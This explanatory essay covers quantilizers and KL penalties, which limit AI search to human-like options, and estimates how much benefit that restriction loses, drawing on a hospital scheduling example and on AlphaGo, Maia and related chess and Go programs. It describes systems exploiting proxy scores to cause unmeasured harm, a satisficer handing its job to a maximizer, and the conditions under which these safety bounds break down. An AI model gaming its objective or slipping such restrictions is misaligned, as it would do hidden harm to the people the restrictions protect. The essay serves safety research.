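# How Much Benefit Is Lost by Limiting Superhuman Search to Human-Like Options

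## What is being restricted and how the loss is measured

Restricting an AI system to human-like options is a proposed way of making powerful systems safer. The system may search as widely as its designers like, but it may act only on options that a person might plausibly have chosen. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they give the system a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for their wishes. A strong search tends to find actions that raise this score while doing damage that it doesn't measure. People seldom take such actions, so a system limited to human-like options should seldom take them either. But some of the best options may also be ones that people would never have taken, and the restriction rules those out too.

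Suppose a hospital wants to perform more operations in the same number of theatres. Its planners draft the monthly timetable by hand and compare perhaps a dozen versions. An AI can compare a billion and rank them by the number of operations completed. The hospital's safety officer proposes letting the AI search without restriction but using only a timetable that one of the hospital's planners might have drawn up. How much of the improvement would the hospital lose under this rule?

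The rule is less clear than it sounds because an option can fail to be "human" in different ways. One timetable runs the operating theatres on an eleven-day cycle instead of a seven-day one, which fits the surgeons' other duties. No planner would think of this, but any planner shown it would adopt it. Another timetable postpones every long and difficult operation because short ones raise the number completed faster. Planners can think of this themselves but reject it because patients would die waiting. A third timetable has four thousand staggered start times and beats every rival in simulation, but nobody can understand why, even with the full timetable in front of them.

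Much of the loss from the safety officer's rule comes from excluding options that people would not think of, while much of the protection comes from excluding options they would think of but refuse. People also refuse some options out of habit, and excluding those adds to the loss. The rule does not screen for whether people can understand an option. A planner might write down an excellent timetable by luck without knowing why it works, and a plan that nobody would have thought of can be perfectly clear once explained. Requiring planners to understand and approve each timetable would be a different restriction with other drawbacks. It would allow the eleven-day cycle and might well block the four thousand start times.

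The safety officer's rule depends only on how likely a person would have been to produce the option, not on why that likelihood is low. It therefore treats an overlooked improvement the same as an equally unlikely lethal shortcut, which is why it both provides safety and loses benefit.

### The base distribution

The base distribution gives the probability that a trusted source, usually humans or a model imitating them, would take each possible action. An option is human-like if it has non-negligible probability under a base distribution drawn from human behaviour. It need not be what a typical person would choose, so a timetable that one planner in five hundred would draw up still counts.

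The obvious way to get a base distribution is to collect records of what people did and train a model to predict their choices. This model, called an imitation policy, can assign a probability to any option, including options absent from the records. But someone has to choose whose behaviour to include, and that choice changes the distribution. An option that is negligible under a model trained on trainee planners may be fairly common under one trained on the best planners in the country, or the reverse.

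It is also difficult to decide how much the predictor should know. A model with complete information about one planner on one morning would put nearly all its probability on the timetable she is about to write, leaving almost nothing to select from. The useful distribution is broader and covers the plans she could well have written if something else had come to mind. This assumes that most of the plans a person fails to make did not occur to her, rather than that she considered and rejected them. How broad to make the distribution is a judgement, and it is hard to see what observation would settle it.

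Taylor et al. (2016), in a survey of open problems in making advanced AI systems reliable, treat the choice of distribution as the main obstacle to the approach. They want a distribution from which a random draw is safe and a random draw from the best 1% will probably solve the task. These requirements are hard to meet together, because a distribution based on very cautious planners is safe but its best 1% may not solve the task, while one wide enough to contain brilliant plans may also contain reckless ones.

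### The quantilizer

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, gave the restriction its standard mathematical form. The quantilizer she proposed ranks options by estimated value, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base distribution.

D(a) is the probability of option a under the base distribution, and U(a) is its estimated value. The designer fixes a cut-off q, for instance 0.01. The system sorts the options from highest U to lowest and adds up D(a) down the list until the total reaches q. If an option would take the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. The system discards everything further down and randomly draws one of the options it kept, each with probability D(a)/q, so that the probabilities sum to one. The "top 1%" is therefore the top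 1% of probability under the base distribution and has little to do with the number of options. A million bizarre timetables at the top of the list may together account for almost none of that probability.

At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. Carey (2019) notes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that as q shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer approaches the best option to which the base distribution gives any probability. Unrestricted search picks the option with the highest estimated value, however unlikely a human would be to take it. It can go beyond the quantilizer's limit because it may choose options that the base distribution rules out.

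The safety argument relies on the quantilizer selecting any option a with probability at most D(a)/q, which is 1/q times its probability under the base distribution. If q = 0.01, a timetable that one planner in 10,000 would produce has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being selected.

A bound on harm follows in a line. Let h(a) be the harm that option a does, which may be unknown to everyone but is never negative, and let k be the expected harm of a plan drawn straight from the base distribution. Then

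expected harm = Σ P(a)h(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)h(a) = k/q,

where P(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. If human timetables lead to an expected one serious accident in 10,000 months, the timetables of a quantilizer with q = 0.01 lead to an expected one in 100 months at worst. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, puts the general pattern as a cost of at most 10 times the base distribution's for the top 10%, at most 100 times for the top 1%, and so on. The worst case arises only if all the harm sits among the highest-scoring plans. Where harm has nothing to do with the score, a quantilizer does no more of it on average than the people it draws on.

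The bound is attractive because it holds without anyone knowing what h looks like. The need to hold for every possible h also explains the quantilizer's form. If a system made some option more than 1/q times as likely as humans do, a hidden harm that fell entirely on that option would break the bound. Any system that meets the bound for every possible harm must therefore keep each option at or below 1/q times its human probability. The most valuable system within this cap is a quantilizer, which raises the best options to the limit and gives the rest zero probability.

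Satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for stopping at "good enough", is simpler but can still lead to extreme plans. Taylor et al. describe a clever system that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the requirement. A satisficer might also reach its target by building a maximizer and handing over the job. MIRI points out that a quantilizer can avoid this if such a handover is very unlikely under the base distribution, because the cap then keeps it rare.

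The bound multiplies k, so it guarantees little if ordinary human behaviour is already dangerous. It also covers only a single draw, and the factor can compound if a system applies the cut-off again at every step of a long plan. Finally, the bound assumes that hidden effects are all harms. Suppose human timetables have hidden benefits of up to one unit as well as hidden harms, and the two cancel on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could still lose 99 units, because the top 1% might contain all the harm and none of the benefit. Carey's version of the guarantee includes this possible loss as an extra term. Carey also proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guaranteed floor. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, so an imperfectly trained one, like those in Carey's experiments with flawed objectives, may fall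 short of it.

The cap limits success just as it limits harm. If planners would find a solution one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most one time in 10,000. A designer can raise that ceiling only by lowering q, which raises the ceiling on harm by the same factor.

Drawing 1/q plans from an imitation policy and keeping the one with the best score is an easy way to approximate a quantilizer when the cut-off q is moderate. The same cap applies, since a plan is at most 100 times as likely to turn up among 100 draws as in one. The computation needed grows quickly as the cut-off shrinks, and a cut-off of one in a million requires a million candidate plans per decision. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on a forum where researchers discuss AI safety, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

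### The softer version: a KL penalty

Developers who train language models by trial and error usually restrain them in a looser way. They let the system depart from the base distribution but charge it for doing so. The usual charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which for a system choosing options with probabilities P(a) is

KL = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/D(a)).

The KL divergence is zero when the system behaves exactly like the base distribution and grows as the system's choices diverge from it. A KL penalty subtracts β times this divergence from the expected score, so a larger β penalizes the same departure more heavily. The system maximizes the penalized score by choosing each option with probability proportional to D(a) × exp(U(a)/β), which multiplies the option's human probability by a factor that rises exponentially with its score.

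A quantilizer's multiplier never exceeds 1/q, however high the score. Under a KL penalty, the multiplier has no preset ceiling and is largest for the options with the most extreme scores, where a faulty score is also likely to mislead most. A cruder system, which adds a bonus for human-likeness to each option's score and takes the option with the highest total, is worse. When options vary continuously, such as in the exact start time of each operation, each option has zero probability under the base distribution, and Carey shows that such a system's possible losses have no limit.

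### The share of gain kept

The cost of the restriction needs a unit that makes sense for timetables and board games alike. Let V_1 be the average value of plain imitation (a quantilizer with q = 1), V_q the average value of a quantilizer with cut-off q, and V_max the value that unrestricted search achieves. The share of gain kept is

(V_q − V_1) / (V_max − V_1).

The share of search's benefit that a restricted system keeps is 0 when the system does no better than imitation and 1 when it does as well as unrestricted search. The loss is 1 minus this share. The benefit is measured from imitation's score because the raw score can make the loss look small. If imitation alone reaches 94% of unrestricted search's score, a restricted system that reaches 95% has kept only a sixth of the benefit.

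The measure is the same whether the hospital counts operations per month or per year, but it can change with other choices of scale, such as measuring a chess engine's advantage in rating points or in games won. The formula should also use the true values of the plans. If unrestricted search has merely found a way to inflate the score, V_max overstates the value of its plan, which may be worth less than imitation, in which case the apparent loss from restricting the search is a benefit.

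For example, suppose a timetable's value is the number of extra operations it allows each month. Of the timetables planners would produce, 90% are worth 10, 9.9% are worth 20 and 0.1% are worth 40. One other timetable, which a planner would produce once in 100 million attempts, is worth 100.

Imitation yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.099 × 20 + 0.001 × 40, or 11.02. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer draws from the best 1% of probability. A tenth of that is on plans worth 40 and the rest is on plans worth 20, so the average is 22. With q = 0.001, nearly all of the probability is on plans worth 40. The plan worth 100 is included both times, but even at q = 0.001 the system selects it only once in 100,000 draws. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a hospital where the rare plan is worth 42 instead of 100.

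| Cut-off q | Average value, rare plan worth 100 | Limit on expected harm | Share kept, rare plan worth 100 | Share kept, rare plan worth 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 11.02 | k | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 20.2 | 10k | 10% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 22 | 100k | 12% | 35% |
| 0.001 | 40 | 1,000k | 33% | 94% |
| 0.000001 | 40.6 | 1,000,000k | 33% | 94% |
| 0.00000001 | 100 | 100,000,000k | 100% | 100% |

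The benefit of searching harder rises in jumps. Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 adds fewer than two operations a month and weakens the protection tenfold. Going from there to q = 0.001 weakens it tenfold again but adds eighteen. Weakening the protection by another factor of a thousand would add almost no benefit, because the rare plan is still too rare to matter.

How far down the table the hospital should go depends on k, the average hidden harm per human timetable that the values leave out. The benefit the hospital can count on is the average value minus the worst-case harm, k/q. If k is 0.01 operations, this benefit is highest at q = 0.001, where it is 40 − 10 = 30. If k is 0.1, the best cut-off rises to q = 0.1, with a guaranteed benefit of 19.2. If k exceeds 1.02, about a tenth of what an ordinary timetable is worth, the hospital does best to imitate its planners without searching.

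Applied to the same plans, a KL penalty with β = 5 gives an average value of about 39, close to what the quantilizer achieves at q = 0.001. But the system now picks the rare plan 24% of the time, about 24 million times as often as a planner would. The KL measure still rates it as closer to human behaviour than the quantilizer, at 4.8 against 6.9, because averaging the logarithm of each departure reduces the effect of a single enormous one. The outcome is also very sensitive to β, with the rare plan coming up 2% of the time at β = 6 and 94% of the time at β = 4. The hospital gains from this if the plan really is worth 100, but if the 100 is an error in the score, the hospital is exposed to the kind of plan that the safety officer was worried about.

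The two right-hand columns of the table describe hospitals with the same planners, habits and cut-offs. At q = 0.001, one hospital loses two thirds of the available gain and the other loses about 6%. Nobody could tell them apart by studying the human timetables, because they differ only in a plan that no planner is ever likely to write. Estimating the loss therefore requires evidence about how good the rarest options are. The best evidence comes from fields where people have already let a machine search without the restriction and compared its results with their own best work.

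## Go: a winning move few humans would have played

The board game Go shows how much is lost by limiting search to human-like options, with few other factors involved. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to enclose more territory than the other. A group of stones is removed when the opponent occupies the last empty point next to it. The designers of a Go program want it only to win, and a program can score a finished game exactly. A rule limiting the program to human-like moves would therefore prevent no hidden harm, so any reduction in playing strength would bring no benefit in return.

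### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played the second of five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. Its move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge of the board. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver, who led the project, explains why the move was such a shock. Go players learn from a young age to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. Playing so high is usually thought to give the opponent too much territory underneath. Some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

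AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one, but move 37 did not win the game by itself. Stronger programs written since then rate it as a very good move but rate some alternatives about as highly, and their estimate of who was ahead hardly changes after it is played.

After the match, Google announced that, according to its data, a human would have played the move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The figure came from one of AlphaGo's components, an imitation policy. After the game, Silver looked up the probability that this policy had given the move.

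The estimate is less reliable than it sounds. The published version of that component learned from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, who are mostly strong amateurs. More than a third of these were handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. The probability describes what strong amateurs would do, and the probability for a world-class professional might be higher or lower. Nobody can check the figure by counting how often people played the move in the same position, because by move 37 almost every game has reached a position that no earlier game contains. The network's estimate for a single rare move could well be wrong by a factor of several.

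People do play moves this unlikely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* project page gives the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in game four, the only game he won. A position has about 250 legal moves, so if nearly all of them had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a player would still choose one of them 2.5% of the time. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), a study of 357 Korean professionals, found that an average game lasts 216 moves. At that length, a game could include up to about five such moves. Most would be blunders, and people rarely find the one that is good.

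### How AlphaGo used human moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol had larger networks and was better trained to judge who was winning, but DeepMind later described it as similar in most respects.

DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict the next move in the KGS games. It predicted correctly 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. The team then trained a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward only for winning. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. A third network, the value network, learned to estimate who would win from a given position. It was trained on 30 million positions, each from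 a different game that the copy had played against itself.

A tree search ties these parts together. From the current position it tries out a large number of possible continuations, and at each step it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average result so far of the continuations that went through the move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(a) is the probability that a policy network gives the move. N is the number of continuations tried from this position, n(a) is how many of them used this move, and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5. When the program reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of playing the game out quickly using a cruder move predictor, then uses this average to update Q for every move that led there. When time runs out, it plays the move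 it has tried most often.

DeepMind had two candidates for P, the network that imitated people and the stronger one trained by self-play. The imitator worked better. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network had learned to concentrate on a single best one. For judging positions, however, a value network based on the self-play player did better than one based on the imitator. AlphaGo's search, which found the most famous inhuman move in Go, therefore started with the imitator's suggestions and judged positions with the value network based on self-play.

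The formula shows how the search could come to choose such an unlikely move. For a move that the search has not yet tried, the second term is a bonus of 5 × P × √N. If P is 1 in 10,000, the bonus is 0.05 after 10,000 continuations and 0.5 after a million (leaving aside an adjustment the program made to the network's raw probabilities). A move that people play 30% of the time would have a bonus of 150 after 10,000 continuations, so the search tries it almost at once. The search tries the unlikely move only when its bonus outweighs the lead of the moves already under study. If the move then turns out well, its Q rises and the search returns to it, however rarely people play it.

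A low human probability makes the program consider a move later but doesn't rule it out, and the delay matters less the longer the program searches. AlphaGo used human probabilities to save computation. Unlike a quantilizer, it had no cap on how far it could raise a move's probability above the human one, so it could be certain to play a move whose human probability was 1 in 10,000.

Search made the program much stronger than imitation alone. Silver and colleagues measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The imitation network playing alone was rated 1,517, and the full program on a single machine was rated 2,890. With that gap, the imitation network should win about one game in 2,700.

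### What a quantilizer would have done

Suppose a quantilizer had replaced AlphaGo at move 37, with the same value estimates and the imitation network as its base distribution. Go is unusually convenient for this because there are only a few hundred legal moves, so the system could list them all with their probabilities instead of sampling thousands of candidates. Dividing move 37's human probability by q gives the ceilings in the table.

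| Cut-off q | Highest possible chance of playing move 37 | Limit on expected harm, per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 10k |
| 0.01 | 1% | 100k |
| 0.001 | 10% | 1,000k |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 10,000k |

The base distribution's expected harm, k, is zero in Go, but the last column shows what the same setting would permit in other domains. A quantilizer that can play move 37 every time can also take any other 1-in-10,000 action every time, if that action scores highest.

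The percentages are upper limits, and the quantilizer reaches them only if it ranks move 37 first. At q = 0.0001, a single higher-scoring move with the same human probability would fill the entire fraction being sampled, so the quantilizer would never play move 37.

The loss from missing the move depends on what the quantilizer plays instead. Suppose that move 37 ranks first and that people play the second-best move 30% of the time. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer plays move 37 1% of the time and the second-best move 99% of the time. If move 37 gives a chance of winning two percentage points higher, the restriction loses 1.98 points on average. If the two moves are about equally good, as later programs suggest was the case here, the restriction loses almost nothing, so move 37 is poor evidence of a large loss even though people were very unlikely to play it.

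Small losses can still add up, since each player makes about a hundred moves a game. The limit also affects combinations of rare moves more than single ones. At q = 0.01, a 1-in-10,000 move can be played at most 1% of the time, so a strategy that needed two separate moves this rare would succeed at most once in 10,000 attempts. A cap on the whole game instead of on each move would be even stricter.

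The choice of base distribution matters as much as the choice of q. If professionals of Lee's strength would have played the move one time in 1,000, a quantilizer built on their games could play it 10% of the time at q = 0.01, with the same limit on harm relative to its human models.

### Programs trained without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which began by playing at random and learned only from games against itself. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

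| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | At the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

A lead of d Elo points corresponds to a winning chance of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points over Master implies 87 wins in 100 games, close to the 89 it got. Its lead of 1,446 points over AlphaGo Lee implies about one loss in 4,000 games. These odds of winning whole games are a poor measure of how much better each move was, because a player who is slightly better on each of a hundred moves may win nearly every game.

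The share of the gain kept depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. If the 2016 imitation network, rated 1,517, is the starting point and AlphaGo Zero is the best available program, Master made 91% of the possible improvement in rating points. The share is much smaller when measured by games won against AlphaGo Zero. The imitation network would win almost none, AlphaGo Zero would win 50% against itself, and Master won 11%, which is 22% of the possible improvement.

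Neither figure measures how much restricting a program to human-like moves weakens it, because Master could play any move and used human games only at the start of its training. The scores also don't isolate the effect of starting with human games, because the programs differed in other ways.

AlphaGo Lee is the worse comparison. It used separate networks of an older design to suggest moves and judge positions. When Silver and colleagues tested the designs on identical training data, the newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added around 600 more. Together these gains equal most of the 1,446-point gap, although they may not carry over exactly from one set-up to another. AlphaGo Lee also relied on input features its designers chose by hand. It trained for several months and ran on 48 of Google's specialized chips, while the version of AlphaGo Zero that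 beat it trained for three days and ran on four.

Master is a closer comparison because it shared AlphaGo Zero's type of network and learning method. But it kept the handmade features and quick playouts of the older programs, so the 327 points include their effect. The AlphaGo Zero that beat Master also had a network twice as deep as the one that beat AlphaGo Lee, and had trained for more than ten times as long. The match therefore doesn't isolate the effect of learning without human games.

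A less famous experiment in the same paper controls for the network's design. DeepMind trained a network with the same architecture as the smaller AlphaGo Zero's to predict the KGS moves, and gave it the same kind of search. The self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. This comparison comes closer to measuring how much strength is lost by using human data, but the human-trained network had also learned to judge positions from human games. A quantilizer needs human data only for its base distribution, and its value estimates can come from any source. The experiment therefore combines the loss from human move suggestions with the loss from human judgement, and AlphaGo had already avoided the second in 2016. A fair test would keep the strongest available judgement and vary only how far the moves may stray from human ones, as some later chess and Go programs do.

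AlphaGo Zero's own choices suggest that limiting it to human-like moves would often lose nothing. In 51% of positions from professional games, the larger network's first choice before any search was the move the professional had played. The figure was 49% for the smaller network, compared with 54% for the network trained specifically to predict human moves. Where the choices differed, AlphaGo Zero's move may still have been one that many professionals would consider. It also rediscovered a number of joseki, the corner sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. If human-like play loses much to AlphaGo Zero, it probably does so in a minority of positions, or by small amounts in many.

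### Human play after AlphaGo

All these calculations assume a fixed base distribution, but human play has since changed. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Silver says that players now regard the fifth-line shoulder hit as reasonable, and that professionals study AlphaGo Zero's joseki and use them in top competitions. In this respect the move resembles the hospital's eleven-day timetable, which planners would adopt once they saw it.

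The change is visible in the records of professional games. In 2023, Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*). They looked at the first 60 moves of each game and evaluated them with KataGo, a freely available superhuman program. For each position, KataGo found its best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The decision quality of the human move is 100% minus the difference between the two. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the human's gives 52%, the quality is 97%.

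Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence never seen before in the records. A game that first departs from the records at move 10 scores 50, and one that does so at move 20 scores 40.

Decision quality was nearly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs. Novelty also jumped, even though new sequences get harder to find as the records grow. The two changes were connected, as novel moves improved by 1.11 percentage points and other moves by only 0.60. Before 2016, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they were only 0.09 points worse.

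Players might have just memorized the machine's moves, which would make them a doubtful source for a trusted distribution. Shin and colleagues still found an improvement after removing the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, when 99% of games have already reached new positions and a memorized sequence no longer helps, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the machine's line. Novelty still increased when the team added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the older records, so that copies of those moves would no longer count as new. Memorization may explain part of the change but hardly all of it. However, the study compares periods and has no group of professionals who never encountered the programs, so other changes after 2016 could have contributed.

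A second study, *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), covers fewer years in more detail. It examined 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019, before and after the public release of the Go program Leela in 2017. Before the release, the average professional move had a winning chance 2.47 percentage points below that of the program's best move. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%, and players chose the program's top suggestion more often. Choi and colleagues point out that professionals are not allowed to consult a program during a match, so the improvement was in the players' own skill. It was greatest early in the game and among younger players.

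A quantilizer would not gain all of that 30%. According to Choi and colleagues, players improved mainly by making fewer and smaller serious errors. A quantilizer already discards the worst moves in its base distribution, so it gains little when people stop playing them. It benefits when the best moves become more common, and the closer match between players' moves and the program's first choice is better evidence of that change.

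The programmer behind KataGo has since built something very close to an adjustable base distribution. The release announcement *KataGo v1.15.x* describes a network that predicts the moves of players of a chosen rank, or of professionals in a chosen year as far back as 1800. Its predictions for the 3-3 invasion, an opening move played deep inside a corner that the opponent has already begun to claim, change abruptly between 2017 and 2018. At one stage of its training, AlphaGo Zero played this invasion more often than any other corner sequence. A quantilizer would have a different cap on the move under the 2015 setting than under the 2019 setting.

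Updating the distribution can therefore recover some of the loss without lowering q. Suppose professionals came to play a move like AlphaGo's shoulder hit one time in 100 instead of one in 10,000. At q = 0.01, the ceiling on that move would rise from 1% to 100%. Lowering q to 0.0001 would have the same effect on this move, but it would also raise the ceiling on every other rare action a hundredfold, while an update raises it only for the moves that people have taken up.

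Human players have not adopted every feature of AI play, and not all the changes in their play are due to AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on each other. By this measure, professionals after 2016 play more like a strong neural-network program than their predecessors did. But the measure began rising around 2008, well before AlphaGo, peaked in 2016–2019, and then settled above its level before the rise. Simpler habits, such as how far players place each stone from the previous one, did not move towards those of the tournament programs in the study.

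Cerioli and colleagues also mention earlier research in which exposure to AI led players to converge on fewer patterns. An updated distribution would then give more probability to the moves AI plays most often and less to others, so a quantilizer could become less likely to play a good move that had gone out of fashion.

Updating also requires someone to run the unrestricted search first. Professionals learned the new moves by watching AlphaGo play them and by studying with its successors, and they risked nothing worse than a lost game. Hospital planners could examine an unrestricted timetable on paper before anyone used it, but some of its harms might appear only once it was in use. If planners adopted such a timetable widely, its hidden harm would enter the base distribution and raise k, which the quantilizer's guarantee depends on.

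## Chess and Go programs kept close to human play

According to one conjecture, a chess engine could play only moves that some group of people would recognize as good and still beat everyone in the group. This is plausible because players usually have several reasonable moves in mind and often choose the wrong one. An engine that reliably chose the right one would outplay them without making any strange moves. Search restricted this way could then be superhuman, although an unrestricted engine might be much stronger.

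People can recognize some good moves that they would never think of, as with the hospital's eleven-day timetable. Most experiments measure how likely people are to play a move, so they test the conjecture only indirectly. People may also approve a move for the wrong reason. A player might welcome a knight move because it threatens the queen, when the engine chose it for an endgame thirty moves later. The unexpected benefit is welcome in chess, but elsewhere people could approve each step in a series without approving the result it leads to.

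### Models of human chess

Chess offers better base distributions than most fields because Lichess, a free chess website, publishes its users' games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine imitation policies, each trained on players in one rating band between 1100 and 1900. The paper also tested Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, which chose the human's move only 33–41% of the time. Stockfish matched people more often when it looked one move deep than five, and most often at fifteen, so weakening it did not make it steadily more human. Limiting an engine's strength is therefore a poor substitute for limiting it to human-like moves.

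*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the original Maia's nine models with one trained on 169 million games. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of moves in a standard set of Lichess positions, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia.

These models are least reliable for the strongest players, whose rare good moves matter most here. Carlson (2026) points out in *Matilda* that Maia-3's training gave all players rated above 2600 together no more weight than a single 100-point band below 2600. When Carlson raised the rating supplied to the model to 3200 in one middlegame position, the probability of its top move fell from 65% to 27%, a swing the training data cannot justify.

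The game records can also misrepresent human play. In Carlson's raw data for players rated above 3000, between 76% and 98% of the moves came from declared bots or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules, mostly by cheating. A base distribution trained on those records would include the output of unrestricted search as if it were human behaviour.

### Tree search as a KL penalty

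*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) added a small tree search to networks that imitate people. The search uses the same formula as AlphaGo's, and a network trained on human games supplies both the probability of each move and the estimate of who is winning. The search follows 50 continuations, and the program then picks each move with a probability equal to the share of those continuations that begin with it.

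This search acts much like a KL penalty. Let D(a) be the human network's probability for a move, Q(a) the move's estimated value on a scale from −1 to +1, and π(a) its share of the N continuations. Jacob and colleagues rely on a 2020 result by Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues, who showed that the shares approximately maximize

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ D(a) log(D(a)/π(a)), where λ ≈ c/√N.

The first sum is the expected result of the game. The second is a KL divergence in the reverse direction from the one defined earlier, so it averages over the human network's choices instead of the system's. The constant c is the strength setting. A larger c keeps the program closer to its human network and gives the value estimates less influence.

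A longer search also weakens the penalty. With AlphaGo's c of 5, λ is about 0.7 after 50 continuations but only 0.005 after a million. The same formula can therefore produce human-like play in a short search and move 37 in a long one.

The solution to the maximization is

π(a) = λD(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that people play a certain move one time in 10,000, and that it beats every alternative by 0.1, which is five percentage points of winning chance. With c = 2 and 50 continuations, the formula gives the move only 1.5 times its human probability. With c = 0.5, it gives the move a share of 29%, or about 2,900 times its human probability. The jump occurs when λ falls below the move's lead of 0.1. Beyond that point the human probability barely affects the move's share, whereas a quantilizer would still cap it.

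A search of 50 continuations cannot reproduce these shares exactly because it tries each move a whole number of times. A move needs a human probability of very roughly 2% to be tried even once, unless the likelier moves turn out badly. Jacob and colleagues' programs were therefore more tightly restricted than the formula suggests, and would almost never have found a move with a human probability of 1 in 10,000.

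### Stronger and more human at the same time

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used three of the Maia models. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested its predictions on games from 2015 and 2016. At each setting, they then played 1,000 games between the network with search and the same network without it. The table gives the results for the Maia model of 1900-rated players and for the Go network, with a draw counted as half a win.

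| Setting c | Chess moves predicted | Chess games won against imitation | Go moves predicted | Go games won against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

As c decreases to 2, the program becomes both stronger and more human-like. At c = 1, it wins more than 90% of its games and still predicts human play better than the imitation policy does. The extra strength makes it a worse predictor than the imitation policy only at c = 0.5.

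Search improves the predictions probably because people look ahead too. The improvement was larger for stronger players and for slower games. For 1900-rated players, it was 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games of fifteen minutes a side with fifteen extra seconds per move.

The imitation policy picks moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it sometimes plays a bad move with a low probability. Jacob and colleagues tested whether this explained the wins by weighting both sides' choices much more heavily toward their most likely moves. At c = 1, the win rates hardly changed, at 92.9% in chess and 94.4% in Go.

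The chess result at c = 1 corresponds to a gain of about 430 Elo points, but the starting point was the Maia model of 1900-rated players, which is hundreds of points weaker than those players. Much of the gain may therefore have brought the program up to human level rather than beyond it. Jacob and colleagues did not test the program against people.

They did not test it against an unrestricted engine either. The imitation policy was the only opponent, so the experiment shows how much a program can gain while staying human-like, but not how much more it could gain without that limit. The result helps estimate the numerator in the formula for the share of gain kept, but the denominator remains unknown.

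### Tests against people

In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested a similar program, Allie, against people. Allie learned from 91 million Lichess games. Its search also averages 50 continuations per move, but it follows more in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. Different versions of Allie, along with Maia, played 7,483 fast games against 2,412 Lichess users.

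Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed at a rating of 2136 without search and 2528 with it. A fixed-length search using the same total computation reached only 2318. Search did not reduce Allie's accuracy at predicting human moves, which was 55.9% with search and 55.7% without.

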